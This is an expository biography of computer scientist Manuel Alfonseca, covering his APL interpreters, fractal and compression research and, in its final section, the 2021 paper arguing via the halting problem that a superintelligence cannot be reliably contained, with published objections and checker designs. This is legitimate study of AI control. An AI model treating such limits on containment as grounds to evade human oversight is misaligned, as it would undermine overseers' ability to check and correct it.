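# Manuel Alfonseca: Computer Scientist and Science Writer

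## Education, university posts and the APL systems built at IBM

Manuel Alfonseca, born in Madrid in 1946, is a Spanish computer scientist and university teacher who also writes novels and popular science. Many readers now come across Alfonseca as first author of "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" (2021), a paper on whether anyone could reliably keep a machine far more intelligent than humans from doing harm. By the time it appeared, Alfonseca had spent 22 years at IBM, much of that time building systems for the programming language APL, and nearly three decades at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid (UAM).

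### Degrees and posts

Alfonseca earned all three of his degrees at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. In *Summarized biographical information*, he dates his degree in telecommunication engineering to 1970, his doctorate in the same field to 1971 and his degree in computer science to 1976. A 1991 author note in the IBM Systems Journal gives the same years for the first two but 1972 for the computer science degree. Alfonseca presumably supplied both notes, so one of the two computer science dates is probably a mistake; the later note gives 1976.

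Alfonseca taught at universities during most of his time at IBM. He lists posts at the Politécnica in 1971–72, 1974–75 and from 1977 to 1993, and a year at the Universidad Complutense, also in Madrid, in 1972–73. He places all his IBM years, from 1972 to 1994, at the UAM-IBM Scientific Center, a research centre that linked the company with the UAM. By 1991, though, the IBM Systems Journal listed him at IBM's Software Technology Laboratory in Madrid and described him as a former member of the Scientific Center.

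Alfonseca moved to the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid (UAM) in 1993. Spanish universities have two main grades of permanent professor, *titular* and, above it, *catedrático*. UAM's *Memoria de Investigación* (1998), an annual research report, lists Alfonseca as a *titular*, and he still held that grade in 2004, so the "full professor" in some English biographies overstates his rank, at least for those years. UAM's *Memoria de Investigación Año 1999* (1999) lists him as deputy director for research, and he later became director of the Escuela Politécnica Superior, the university's engineering school. Alfonseca dates his directorship from 2001 to 2004. It must have begun partway through 2001, because UAM's *Memoria 2001* (2001) still lists Javier Garrido Salas as director and Alfonseca as deputy for teaching staff. UAM's *Memoria de Investigación Año 2003* (2003) lists him as director, and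 its *Memoria de Investigación Año 2004* (2004) reports that a new team took over after elections on 2 December 2004. Biographies differ on his present title, some giving honorary professor and others emeritus, and the university's reports from these years are too early to show which is right.

### APL and the cost of a new computer

APL began as a notation for describing data processing, which Kenneth Iverson set out in the 1962 book *A Programming Language*. The first APL workspace at IBM opened to users in November 1966, according to the IBM Systems Journal. Single symbols in the language act on whole arrays of numbers. Take the expression

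`+/2×3 1 4`

APL evaluates expressions from right to left. The multiplication first doubles each number in the list 3 1 4 to give 6 2 8, and `+/` then adds those up to give 16. A FORTRAN programmer of the period would have written a loop to do the same calculation.

A computer needs another program to run such a line. A compiler translates a whole program into machine code beforehand, while an interpreter reads the program and carries it out directly. Full APL more or less requires an interpreter. One of its operations runs a piece of text as APL, for instance, and a compiler could handle that only by including an interpreter in its output. Interpreted programs usually run at least ten times slower than compiled ones, so the people who built APL systems tried to make them faster by writing the interpreter in assembly language, the symbolic form of one type of processor's instructions. The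 interpreter then ran only on that type of processor.

The Madrid group ran into this problem twice in quick succession. In 1974 it began an APL system for the IBM System/7, a small computer that read sensors in laboratories and factories. Memory could be as small as 16K two-byte words, so the group split the interpreter into modules that moved in and out of memory as needed. *An APL Interpreter and System for a Small Computer* (Alfonseca, Tavera and Casajuana, 1977) describes the result. Adin Falkoff, one of the original developers of APL, recalled in a history for the IBM Systems Journal that IBM never sold the system, but that several research laboratories used it and the Scientific Center ran an experimental agricultural project with it. The interpreter had taken about four person-years. Then IBM brought out a successor to the System/7, the Series/1, with a different architecture and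 assembly language, and in 1976 asked the Madrid group for an APL system for that too.

### Writing the interpreter once

In *A Machine-Independent APL Interpreter*, Alfonseca and Tavera (1978) explained how they avoided rewriting the interpreter for each machine. They wanted it to fit minicomputers as well as mainframes, so they accepted a small loss of speed to keep it small. None of the existing languages suited them. FORTRAN handled single bits and one-byte integers badly, and its compilers usually could not produce code that several users could share at once. PL/I had neither problem, but its compilers implemented different subsets of the language on different machines. Macros, which are named shorthand for groups of assembly instructions, would have required at least 30 definitions for addition alone, or one extremely complicated definition.

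So they designed a language of their own and called it the Intermediate Language, or IL. They went through the assembly languages of nine IBM machines, picked out the most common operations and gave these a more readable notation. IL has no if-then-else and no loop construct, only jumps, because jumps are what processors provide. Its one assumption about the computer is that memory consists of consecutively numbered units of some fixed size. Two declarations show how close to the machine it stays:

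`A←1 2 3`
`B=A[1]`

The first line reserves space for three integers. The second makes `B` another name for the second integer's memory location, without copying anything (IL counts from zero). Many IL symbols translate into a single machine instruction, so even a very simple compiler could produce tight code.

The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Write the APL interpreter in IL. Nobody has to do this again.
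2. Write a compiler from IL into the assembly language of the target machine. Alfonseca and Tavera wrote theirs in APL, on a System/370 mainframe that already had the language. That made the compiler slow, but it had to translate the interpreter only once per machine.
3. Run the interpreter through the compiler, which yields an APL interpreter for the target machine.
4. Add a supervisor, the part that handles terminals, disks and the sharing of the machine among users. This part depends on the machine, and the group wrote it separately each time.

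For the next computer, a programmer rewrites only the last stage of the compiler, the code generator, and supplies a new supervisor.

Alfonseca and Tavera compared the alternatives by estimating the effort of putting APL on *n* different machines. They also wrote three sample routines in each language to see how much space the compiled instructions took on a System/370.

| Interpreter written in | Effort for *n* machines (person-months) | Three sample routines (bytes) |
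|---|---|---|
| Assembly language | 24*n* | 2,700 |
| FORTRAN, with the optimising compiler | 12 | 5,192 |
| PL/I | 12 | 8,496 |
| IL | 14 + *n* | 3,006 |

For three machines, the formulas give 72 person-months in assembly language and 17 in IL. The figure for FORTRAN and PL/I is lower, at 12, but it is a minimum and assumes that every new machine has a suitable compiler. Code size decided the choice in favour of IL, whose routines were about 11 percent larger than hand-written assembly, while the optimised FORTRAN routines were 92 percent larger. The samples covered only about 3 percent of the interpreter, although Alfonseca and Tavera had chosen the parts that run most often. The formula for IL also has no term for the supervisors.

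The whole interpreter was a better test, taking up 74K bytes when translated for the System/370. This was less than IBM's mainframe APL system, APLSV, but the interpreter ran about 1.15 times slower on average. Some of the slowdown may come from the Madrid interpreter's different algorithms, which were chosen to save space, rather than from IL. Alfonseca and Tavera were still debugging the program when they published, but they already had compilers for the System/370, the Series/1 and an experimental computer. The last two had each taken one person-month.

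### The IBM PC and the interpreter generator

The Series/1 gave a program only 64K bytes for its data. To make room for more, the group devised what it called an elastic workspace, which moved unused APL objects to disk and brought them back when a program referred to them. About 40 IBM sites used a version of this system, Falkoff wrote in the IBM Systems Journal, though again the company never offered it for sale.

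The method became the basis of products for the IBM Personal Computer. On this machine too, a program could reach only 64K bytes directly, but it could switch between blocks of memory, so the group moved the elastic workspace from disk into main memory, where it worked much faster. A single module, written by hand in assembly language, handled the switching, so the IL compiler could ignore it. IBM released the system in 1983. Alfonseca's *Selection of publications* lists two papers on it with Tavera and J. Rojas, one for a conference in Helsinki in 1984 and a fuller one from 1985.

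Users soon reached a limit in this design, because the table of names and the execution stack could not grow past 32K bytes. Between 1983 and 1985 the group wrote a second interpreter to remove the limit. It kept everything in a single large workspace and copied objects into a small, directly reachable area whenever it had to operate on them. Fewer than a tenth of its modules needed changes by hand. The group also worked with IBM's Tokyo Scientific Center to produce Japanese versions, adding two-byte characters for kanji.

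A third interpreter, written from 1985 with IBM's scientific centre in Winchester, England, implemented APL2, a successor to APL that allows arrays inside arrays. Alfonseca, David Selby and Ron Wilks reviewed the series of interpreters in "The APL IL Interpreter Generator", published in the IBM Systems Journal in 1991. Their best case was the version for the Intel 80386 processor, which took 13 person-weeks to produce and debug. IBM shipped it six months after work started. Two people who knew neither IL nor the machine code of the RISC System/6000 workstation moved the interpreter to that machine in about ten person-weeks.

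The article also cites estimates of about 30 person-years for a complete APL system written in assembly language. Comparing this with the 13 weeks would overstate the method's savings, because the 13 weeks exclude writing the APL2 interpreter itself, and the 80386 version could reuse the programs that drove printers, screens and files on earlier PCs. The figures support the narrower claim made in 1978 that, once the interpreter existed, adapting it to another machine would take little work.

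Alfonseca, Selby and Wilks said the group had not used C because it was in its infancy when they designed IL in 1977. By 1991 C, which is also close to the machine, had become widespread, but they still preferred IL for the freedom it gave them in laying out memory. They acknowledged that C compilers catch mistakes that their own let through.

The 1991 article lists nine IBM products built this way: eight APL and APL2 systems and LETSMATH, an educational program from IBM Japan with a hidden APL interpreter. The author note in the same issue attributes eleven international products to Alfonseca's work as a whole. Alfonseca later gave the total as sixteen, plus five for use inside IBM. He is the only source for that higher count and for the 1986 date of his promotion to Senior Technical Staff Member, although the journal confirms the rank. The journal also lists two IBM Outstanding Technical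 Achievement Awards, for 1983 and 1985. Other biographies add a third from 1981 and a Technical Paper Award from 1989.

### Early work on AI techniques

Besides the interpreters, Alfonseca wrote several papers on doing artificial intelligence in APL. His publication list has two from 1986, written with M. J. Tobar, on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Papers on neural networks (1990) and genetic algorithms (1991) followed. He used these techniques, which others had invented, to argue that APL suited newer kinds of problems than those it was first used for.

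In a 1991 survey article in the IBM Systems Journal, Alfonseca described AP998, an add-on to APL2 for logic programming. It accepts rules in something near plain English and attaches a plausibility from 0 to 100 to each. A conclusion's plausibility is the product of the rule's and the premise's, divided by 100, so a rule at 78 and a premise at 80 give about 62. In his worked example, a lion lies on Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays, and a unicorn lies on Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays. One day both tell Alice that yesterday was one of their lying days. AP998 found that the day was Thursday, when the lion tells the truth about Wednesday and the unicorn lies about it, and could list the rules it had used. It took 18.5 milliseconds, compared with 38 for a short program in ordinary APL2. Alfonseca expected a larger advantage on problems with many more rules, but gave no measurements for those.

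Neural networks suited APL better. Alfonseca stored a whole network as one square table of numbers, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. Each neuron also has a threshold that its input must exceed before it responds. He folded the thresholds into the same table by adding one extra neuron that always outputs 1. A single line then updates every neuron at once:

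`Z←(INPUT+A+.×CONEC)>0`

Here `A` holds the current outputs and `CONEC` holds the table of connections. The symbols `+.×` multiply the two as matrices, and the comparison with zero determines which neurons respond. The program repeats the line until nothing changes. In a network without feedback, this takes at most as many rounds as there are layers, usually three.

Alfonseca acknowledged that training neural networks in APL was slow, because training repeats a loop many times and an interpreter runs loops slowly. Running a trained network is largely unaffected, because nearly all the time goes into the matrix product, which is already machine code inside the interpreter. Alfonseca also wrote a paper on genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selection and recombination, for the APL conference at Stanford in August 1991. He continued this work when he moved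 to UAM two years later.

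## Research at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid: grammars, simulated life and compression

Much of Alfonseca's research at UAM concerned systems in which a few simple rules, applied repeatedly, produce complex results. Two of his doctoral students became his main co-authors. Alfonso Ortega looked for equivalences between several such systems in his thesis, *Equivalencias entre algunos sistemas complejos* (2000). Manuel Cebrián Ramos, who later co-wrote the superintelligence paper, worked on measuring information by compression in his thesis, *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (2007).

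### Drawing a curve with a grammar

Aristid Lindenmayer introduced L systems in 1968 to model biological development. An L system starts from a string of symbols and rewrites every symbol at once according to fixed rules. To draw a picture, a program reads the string as instructions for a pen, traditionally called a turtle. `F` moves the turtle forward one step, drawing a line, while `+` and `-` turn it by a fixed angle.

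Alfonseca and Ortega (1996), in *Representation of fractal curves by means of L systems*, used the Koch snowflake as an example. The starting string is `F++F++F`, the angle is 60 degrees, and there is one rule that matters:

`F ::= F-F++F-F`

The starting string draws a triangle. The rule then replaces each straight step with four steps that form a line with a pointed bump in the middle. The next round adds a bump to each of those four steps, and after five rounds the outline has 3,072 steps. The program shrinks the steps to a third of their length each time, so the figure keeps its size while the outline becomes a third longer each round, without limit.

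Other programs drew fractals by giving each symbol a fixed arrow instead of a turtle instruction. Alfonseca and Ortega proved that a turtle can draw any curve that arrows can, and that arrows can draw any turtle curve if the angle and the rules meet certain conditions. Their proof is an algorithm that converts one kind of L system into the other. They also argued that richer drawing instructions made some extensions other researchers had proposed for L systems unnecessary. A fuller study of these equivalences appeared in the IBM Journal of Research and Development in 1997.

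### From a rule to a dimension, and back

The dimension of a fractal describes how its number of pieces grows as the pieces get smaller. A line contains three pieces a third of its length, so its dimension is log 3 / log 3 = 1. A square contains nine squares a third as wide, so its dimension is log 9 / log 3 = 2. Each side of the Koch curve contains four copies of itself at a third of the size, so its dimension is log 4 / log 3, about 1.26.

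The usual methods estimate a curve's fractal dimension from the drawing, such as by covering it with smaller and smaller boxes and counting them. Alfonseca and Ortega calculated it from the grammar instead in *Determination of fractal dimensions from equivalent L systems* (2001). Their program counts the drawing steps on the right-hand side of the rule, which gives *N* = 4 for the Koch curve. It then follows the turns to find *d*, the straight-line distance from start to finish. The two outer steps each cover 1 and the two sloping steps each cover a half, so *d* = 3. The dimension is log *N* / log *d*. An earlier version of the program was written in APL2, and *Using APL2 to compute the dimension of a fractal* (Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente, 2000) says that the language made the computation quite easy.

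The calculation is harder for curves that retrace themselves. In one example, the rule has ten drawing steps, but the turtle goes over part of its path twice, so the correct *N* is 9.41. In another, the overlaps appear only after further rounds of rewriting. The simple formula gives 1.77 for that curve, but the program repeats the calculation on longer and longer strings, and its results settle at about 1.6. This can be very slow because the strings grow exponentially.

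To detect overlaps, the program must determine exactly when two points coincide, and rounding errors in decimal coordinates could make it wrong. It therefore records each point as a list of whole numbers, one for each direction the turtle can face, and cancels steps that add up to zero. The method covers only L systems whose rules all lead to the same dimension and leave the turtle facing the way it started, although Alfonseca and Ortega said most fractals in the literature belonged to the class they had treated.

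The reverse procedure, searching for an L system with a chosen dimension, is also useful. In the 1996 paper, a randomised Koch curve looked like a coastline but was slightly too jagged, since real coastlines usually have dimensions between 1.15 and 1.25. In 2003 Ortega, Abdel Latif Abu Dalhoum and Alfonseca published a way to search for such L systems using grammatical evolution.

Each candidate in grammatical evolution is a list of whole numbers, and a grammar turns the list into an L system. If the grammar allows three ways to continue and the next number is 14, the program divides 14 by 3 and uses the remainder, 2, to pick an option. Every list therefore produces a well-formed L system, even after mutation or recombination. The program calculates each candidate's dimension from its rules, without drawing anything, and favours those closest to the target.

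Running times were erratic, however. In *Grammatical Evolution with Restarts for Fast Fractal Generation*, Cebrian, Alfonseca and Ortega (2008) found that they followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very long runs are common enough to dominate the average. Their solution was to abandon slow runs and restart with new random candidates. In tests for dimensions 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2, restarting cut the average time by up to a factor of ten. The best time to restart varied greatly with the target dimension, and Cebrián Ramos tried limits of 1 to 5 generations for dimension 2 and 500 to 2,000 for dimension 1.8.

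### Measuring likeness by compression

A compressor such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to where they occurred before. If two files have much in common, the pair compresses to little more than one of them alone. Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi turned this into a measure, the normalized compression distance (NCD), in *Clustering by compression*:

`NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))`

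Here `C(x)` is the compressed size of file *x*, and `xy` is the two files joined end to end. Suppose *x* compresses to 100 kilobytes and *y* to 120. If the joined file compresses to 130, the distance is 30/120, or 0.25. If the files share almost nothing and the joined file compresses to 215, the distance is 115/120, or about 0.96.

In the underlying theory, the compressed size stands in for a file's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the file. No algorithm can compute this length for every file. Cebrián Ramos attributed this limit to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can solve it. The NCD is therefore always an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the compressor.

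In *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005), Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente showed that this distance can be badly wrong when files exceed the compressor's limit. A file's distance from itself should be close to zero. They checked this on files of increasing length from the Calgary Corpus, a standard test collection, using gzip, bzip2 and PPMZ, which represent the three main types of compressor. Gzip looks for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes. If someone joins a 200-kilobyte file to a copy of itself, the matching passage is always 200 kilobytes back, so gzip misses it and compresses the copy as if it were new. Bzip2 has a similar problem because it splits its input into blocks. They advised making sure that the two files together fit within the compressor's limit.

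A researcher whose account appeared on Digital Humanities Now ran into this problem when using gzip to compare a text of about 39,000 words with itself. The distance was 0.97, close to the value for unrelated files. The explanation was in the 2005 paper. Borbely (2015) studied the problem for large files and noted that most applications of the NCD had used fairly small ones. Studies of music, for instance, had used MIDI files, which are much smaller than MP3s.

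In a 2007 paper in IEEE Transactions on Information Theory, Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega examined how errors in files affect the NCD. They modelled the effect of random noise with a differential equation, which also explained why other researchers had sometimes obtained distances above 1. They then added noise to real data. Two works by Edgar Allan Poe, mitochondrial DNA from a mouse and a rat, and two pieces by Mozart followed the expected pattern, but pictures of faces did not. They also used the NCD to group texts by five writers, including Shakespeare and Agatha Christie, and the groups deteriorated only slowly as the noise increased. Groups of mammals based on DNA deteriorated somewhat faster. The evidence that the NCD resists noise is therefore stronger for text than for data in general.

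The group also used the NCD to compose music. A genetic algorithm started with random melodies and favoured those with the smallest distance from a set of guide pieces by one composer. The rises and falls in pitch mattered more than note lengths, which allowed a simpler version of the program. Cebrián Ramos wrote that the results recalled the composer's style, but a small distance by itself shows only that the compressor found shared patterns, which a listener may or may not hear.

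The NCD was also used to find copied programming assignments. Cebrián and others built it into AC, an open-source program that compares every pair of submissions and flags the suspiciously similar ones. Such detectors are difficult to test because teachers rarely know for certain who copied from whom. In work published in 2009, the group therefore generated assignments artificially. They used grammatical evolution to write APL2 functions that calculate a given formula, such as cos(log *x*), and then to produce plagiarised versions that borrowed from one or two of the originals. Because the researchers knew every act of copying in these collections, they could check what a detector found and missed. How well a detector's score predicts its performance on students' work depends on whether students disguise their copying in similar ways.

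Researchers still use the NCD. *Context Steering* (2025), for example, tested a new way of classifying text and audio with it.

### Simulations for teaching and research

Simulation is the oldest of Alfonseca's research interests. His publication list begins with a 1970 article on a digital simulation of the adrenal cortex, and he wrote simulation languages in APL during the 1970s. In 1997 he and several colleagues at UAM introduced OOCSMP, a language for describing systems that change continuously over time. A teacher could describe an ecosystem, for example, in OOCSMP, and a compiler would turn the description into a Java program that students ran in a web page. With Juan de Lara and Estrella Pulido, Alfonseca used OOCSMP to generate courses semi-automatically on subjects including ecology and electronics.

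Alfonseca and de Lara also wrote OOCSMP models of ant colonies, in which simulated ants forage and the colonies evolve. Other joint work ranged from the spread of AIDS and hepatitis B to electrical discharges in spacecraft radio equipment.

Several more papers dealt with cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes state step by step, following a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. Alfonseca and Ortega showed in 2000 that L systems can represent some of them. Later papers, mostly with Abu Dalhoum and Ortega, used cellular automata to scramble images and sound.

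### Cellular automata and the multiverse

Alfonseca and Francisco José Soler Gil, a philosopher at the University of Seville, used cellular automata to study a more philosophical subject, fine tuning. This is the observation that life seems to depend on the constants of nature having almost exactly the values they have. By one calculation, stars would make almost no carbon or almost no oxygen if the force that holds atomic nuclei together changed by more than 0.5 percent. Some physicists explain fine tuning with a multiverse. They argue that if there are enough universes with different constants, a few will suit life, and observers can exist only in those.

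In *Is the multiverse hypothesis capable of explaining the fine tuning of nature*, Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2011) argued that every proposed multiverse is either too small or too large to explain fine tuning. String theory may allow 10<sup>500</sup> universes, but all of them obey quantum laws, which life probably needs. A multiverse containing only classical physics might have no life anywhere, which leaves unexplained why the actual multiverse permits life. A defender can answer that an explanation may be good even if it raises a further question. William Stoeger, whom the paper quotes in support, accepted that a well-evidenced multiverse would provide "some explanation".

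According to Soler Gil and Alfonseca, only the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal escapes this objection. Tegmark suggested that every consistent mathematical structure exists as a physical universe, which leaves no selection of universes to explain. But if so, we should expect to live in a typical universe among those that allow observers, with laws no more regular than our existence requires. The laws of our universe do not appear to change over time, so Soler Gil and Alfonseca used cellular automata as miniature universes to test whether complex structures need constant laws.

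They first took four one-dimensional automata with complex behaviour and altered their rules. Of the 124 possible changes to a single entry in a rule, 49 left the behaviour complex. After a second change, 22 of 120 remained complex. Most of the other automata became chaotic.

They then turned to the Game of Life, John Conway's two-dimensional automaton, in which a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours and a living cell survives if it has two or three. In a variant named HighLife, six living neighbours also bring a dead cell to life. They used a genetic algorithm to search for starting patterns that produced many gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid. Life averaged 15.1 gliders per experiment and HighLife 4.7, while a universe that switched between the two rules every 25 steps averaged 8.4. The exact ranking means little, because there were only seven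 experiments of each type and several produced little of interest, but the results show that gliders can appear under changing laws.

The final step used gliders, which can serve as signals in logic gates, from which one can build any computer. Soler Gil and Alfonseca found four rules, including Life, under which the same gates work, and concluded that the gates would also work in a universe that switched among the four in any order. Since there are infinitely many such switching schedules and only four constant rules, they took the probability of constant laws to be "4 divided by infinity", or zero, and inferred that Tegmark's multiverse makes a universe like ours inexplicable.

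This is the weakest part of the argument. The experiments support the claim that complexity can survive some changes in the laws, but the figure of zero depends on how the possibilities are weighted. A weighting that favoured laws with short descriptions would give constant laws a substantial share, and the claim that all mathematical structures exist does not settle which weighting is right. The step from grids of cells to physical universes is also uncertain, and Soler Gil and Alfonseca made their conclusion conditional on it. They published a shorter version in the Journal for General Philosophy of Science in 2013.

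### Automata theory and a question of decidability

Alfonseca also had a background in the theory of what computers can and cannot do, and published textbooks on automata and formal languages in 1987, while he was at IBM, and in 2007. Researchers in this field classify abstract machines, up to the Turing machine, by the languages they can recognise.

In 2005 he and Blanca Cases published a paper in Theoretical Computer Science on whether a certain question about L systems is decidable, meaning that a single algorithm could answer it correctly in every case. It concerns the simplest L systems, in which each symbol has one rule and its neighbours make no difference. The length of the string may change at each step, and the question is whether it ever stays the same from one step to the next. Take the rules

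`A ::= BB`
`B ::= C`
`C ::= CC`

Starting from `A`, the strings are `A`, `BB`, `CC`, `CCCC` and so on, with lengths 1, 2, 2, 4, 8. The length stays the same at the second step, then grows again.

If no rule deletes symbols, the question is easy. The length stays the same only when every symbol present turns into exactly one symbol, and the set of symbols present eventually repeats in a cycle, so a program needs to check only finitely many steps. Rules that delete symbols make the question much harder, because gains and losses might cancel at some very distant step. Running the L system will reveal a pause if there is one, but if there is none, the program will run forever. Cases and Alfonseca called their paper "Towards a proof" of decidability, which leaves the general question open.

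## The paper on containing a superintelligence: how it came about and what it proves

In his most widely reported paper, Alfonseca and five co-authors use a theorem from 1936 to argue that nobody could be certain of containing a superintelligence. A superintelligence is a machine far above the human level in nearly every field, and containing it means keeping it from harming humans. Alfonseca's clearest link to his co-authors is through one of them, his former doctoral student Manuel Cebrián Ramos. Alfonseca is listed as principal adviser on Cebrián's thesis, with Alfonso Ortega as co-adviser.

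The two went on publishing together for a few years, mostly on compression and fractals. Their last joint preprint from that period on Alfonseca's publication list dates from November 2010. The next one listed is the superintelligence paper, which the group posted on arXiv, a public preprint server, on 4 July 2016. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a revised version in volume 70, in January 2021. Cebrián, Abeliuk and Rahwan changed employers between the two versions.

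| Author | Affiliation in 2016 | Affiliation in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Manuel Alfonseca | UAM, Madrid | UAM, Madrid |
| Manuel Cebrián | Data61, part of Australia's national research agency, Melbourne | Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin |
| Antonio Fernández Anta | IMDEA Networks Institute, Madrid | IMDEA Networks Institute, Madrid |
| Lorenzo Coviello | Google | University of California San Diego |
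| Andrés Abeliuk | Melbourne School of Engineering | University of Chile, Santiago |
| Iyad Rahwan | MIT Media Lab | Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin |

Coviello was still at Google in 2021. According to a note in the journal version, Coviello did the work before joining the company, so at least Coviello's part must predate the 2016 preprint.

The authors did not record in either version who proposed the idea or who did what. Alfonseca's name comes first in a list that is not alphabetical. First place usually indicates the main contributor, but it does not show who had the idea. They thanked the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson for comments and gave special thanks to Roberto Moriyón, a co-author of Alfonseca's from the 1990s.

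### What changed between the versions

The theorem and its proof are the same in both versions, but the claims around them differ. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they limited the claim to "total containment" and added a paragraph on approximate solutions, which might bring the rate of error close to zero but never to zero. They also strengthened one claim, changing the abstract's description of the necessary simulation from "infeasible" to "impossible".

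Both versions start from the work of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divided proposals for controlling a superintelligence into those that limit what it can do, for instance by isolating it, and those that give it goals that match human interests. He found weaknesses in all of them. A machine told to maximise happiness, for example, might destroy life on Earth and run simulations of happy thoughts instead. Alfonseca and the others set such difficulties aside and asked whether, even in the best case, anyone could check that a superintelligence was harmless.

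### The halting problem

The halting problem is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. Running a program gives an answer only if it stops.

A mathematician could use a general test to check a conjecture by writing a program that searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. The test would show whether a counterexample exists, however long the search might take.

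Turing proved that no such test can exist, and Alonzo Church showed it independently. A common proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a program, `Halt`, that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use `Halt` inside another program, `Contrary`. When `Contrary` receives the text of a program, it uses `Halt` to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If it would, `Contrary` goes into an endless loop. Otherwise, `Contrary` stops.

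When `Contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `Halt` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `Halt` predicts that it will loop forever. `Halt` is wrong either way, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop. The halting problem is therefore undecidable.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues described a machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They split containment into two tasks. The first is to decide whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans, and the second is to block the program if so and let it run otherwise. Their theorem concerns the first task, which they called the harming problem.

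1. Suppose an algorithm, `Harm`, always finishes and correctly decides, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, `HaltHarm`, that first runs *T* on *I* with no way of affecting the outside world, and then does something that harms humans.
3. `HaltHarm` reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, nobody gets hurt.
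4. Apply `Harm` to `HaltHarm`. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops. If the answer is "harmless", *T* never stops.
5. `Harm` would thus solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Since that is impossible, `Harm` cannot exist.

The proof is sound, and computer scientists have used the same method for decades. Alfonseca called the approach "a standard methodology in theoretical computer science" in an email to the reporter Jordan Pearson, quoted in Motherboard's *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible* (2016). The argument would work equally well with any other action in place of the harmful one. If the last step of the new program printed the letter A, the argument would show that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print an A.

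Alfonseca and his co-authors also wrote that any solution to the harming problem would have to simulate the program in isolation. The proof does not depend on this claim, because it rules out every algorithm, including those that examine a program's code without running it.

The theorem applies to Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an unlimited tape for memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible internal states, so if it runs long enough without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a larger computer could settle the question by monitoring it until it did one or the other. This is little help in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states.

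### From all programs to one machine

The theorem is about programs in general, but a superintelligence would be one particular program. To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, the authors assumed that it could simulate any Turing machine and might receive any Turing machine's program and data as input. They also assumed that its programming language included an operation that harms humans. From this they concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem either.

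This step is less secure than the theorem. A machine could accept any program, run it in isolation and display the result. It could then simulate every Turing machine, and the language its designers used might well include harmful operations. But if the machine never uses them, and displaying a result harms nobody, it is harmless on every input. Its designers could establish this without knowing which programs it receives will stop. Being able to run any program therefore does not by itself make a machine's behaviour undecidable. The difficulty arises only when its harmful actions depend on the outcomes of arbitrary computations, as they do in `HaltHarm`.

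Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made a related objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accepted the mathematics, which they traced to a 1953 result by Henry Gordon Rice, but argued that engineers could build an AI that did not execute arbitrary programs. They doubted that a machine that systematically executed arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent, since a superintelligence would presumably choose computations that were likely to finish and to help with its task. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with pencil and paper is in effect a universal machine. CSER pointed out that this does not make people unpredictable in principle.

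The paper's definition of a superintelligent machine also requires very little intelligence. An ordinary laptop connected to a printer would meet it if the laptop had unlimited memory. If the argument proved that a superintelligence could not be contained, it would also prove that such a laptop could not be contained.

### Checking particular programs

The theorem rules out an algorithm that always gives an answer, is always right and works for every program. An algorithm that lacks one of these properties may still be useful.

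CSER's main argument was that engineers care about particular programs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. The 2021 paper includes a similar caveat in its list of definitions, that the halting theorem does not rule out predicting whether particular programs will halt.

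Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard particular cases can be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols of any machine with the same number of states that starts with a blank tape and eventually stops. The best five-state machine known when they wrote, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The authors thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, which would be vastly larger, would be even harder to check.

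These examples weaken CSER's claim that writing a program with an outcome nobody can predict in principle "takes deliberate effort", since for decades researchers could not analyse very small machines that nobody had designed to be hard to analyse. But particular cases can be solved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that Marxen and Buntrock's machine is the champion. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a long program with a clear structure can be easier to analyse than a short, chaotic one.

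The 2021 version adds a supporting remark that the busy beaver problem may be solvable for any given number of states, but that the algorithms that solve it must become more complex without limit as the number grows. A correct algorithm always exists for a finite list of cases, even if it is only a table of the right answers. The theorem does not show how to find that table, but it does not rule it out.

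### Cautious checkers and checkable designs

A checker can also avoid the impossibility result by rejecting every program it cannot prove harmless. It could search for a proof for a day, approve the program if it finds one, and otherwise keep the program switched off. If the definition of harm is right and the proof system is sound, this checker will never approve a harmful program. The theorem implies only that it will reject some harmless ones, such as a `HaltHarm` whose first stage runs forever when the checker cannot prove that it does.

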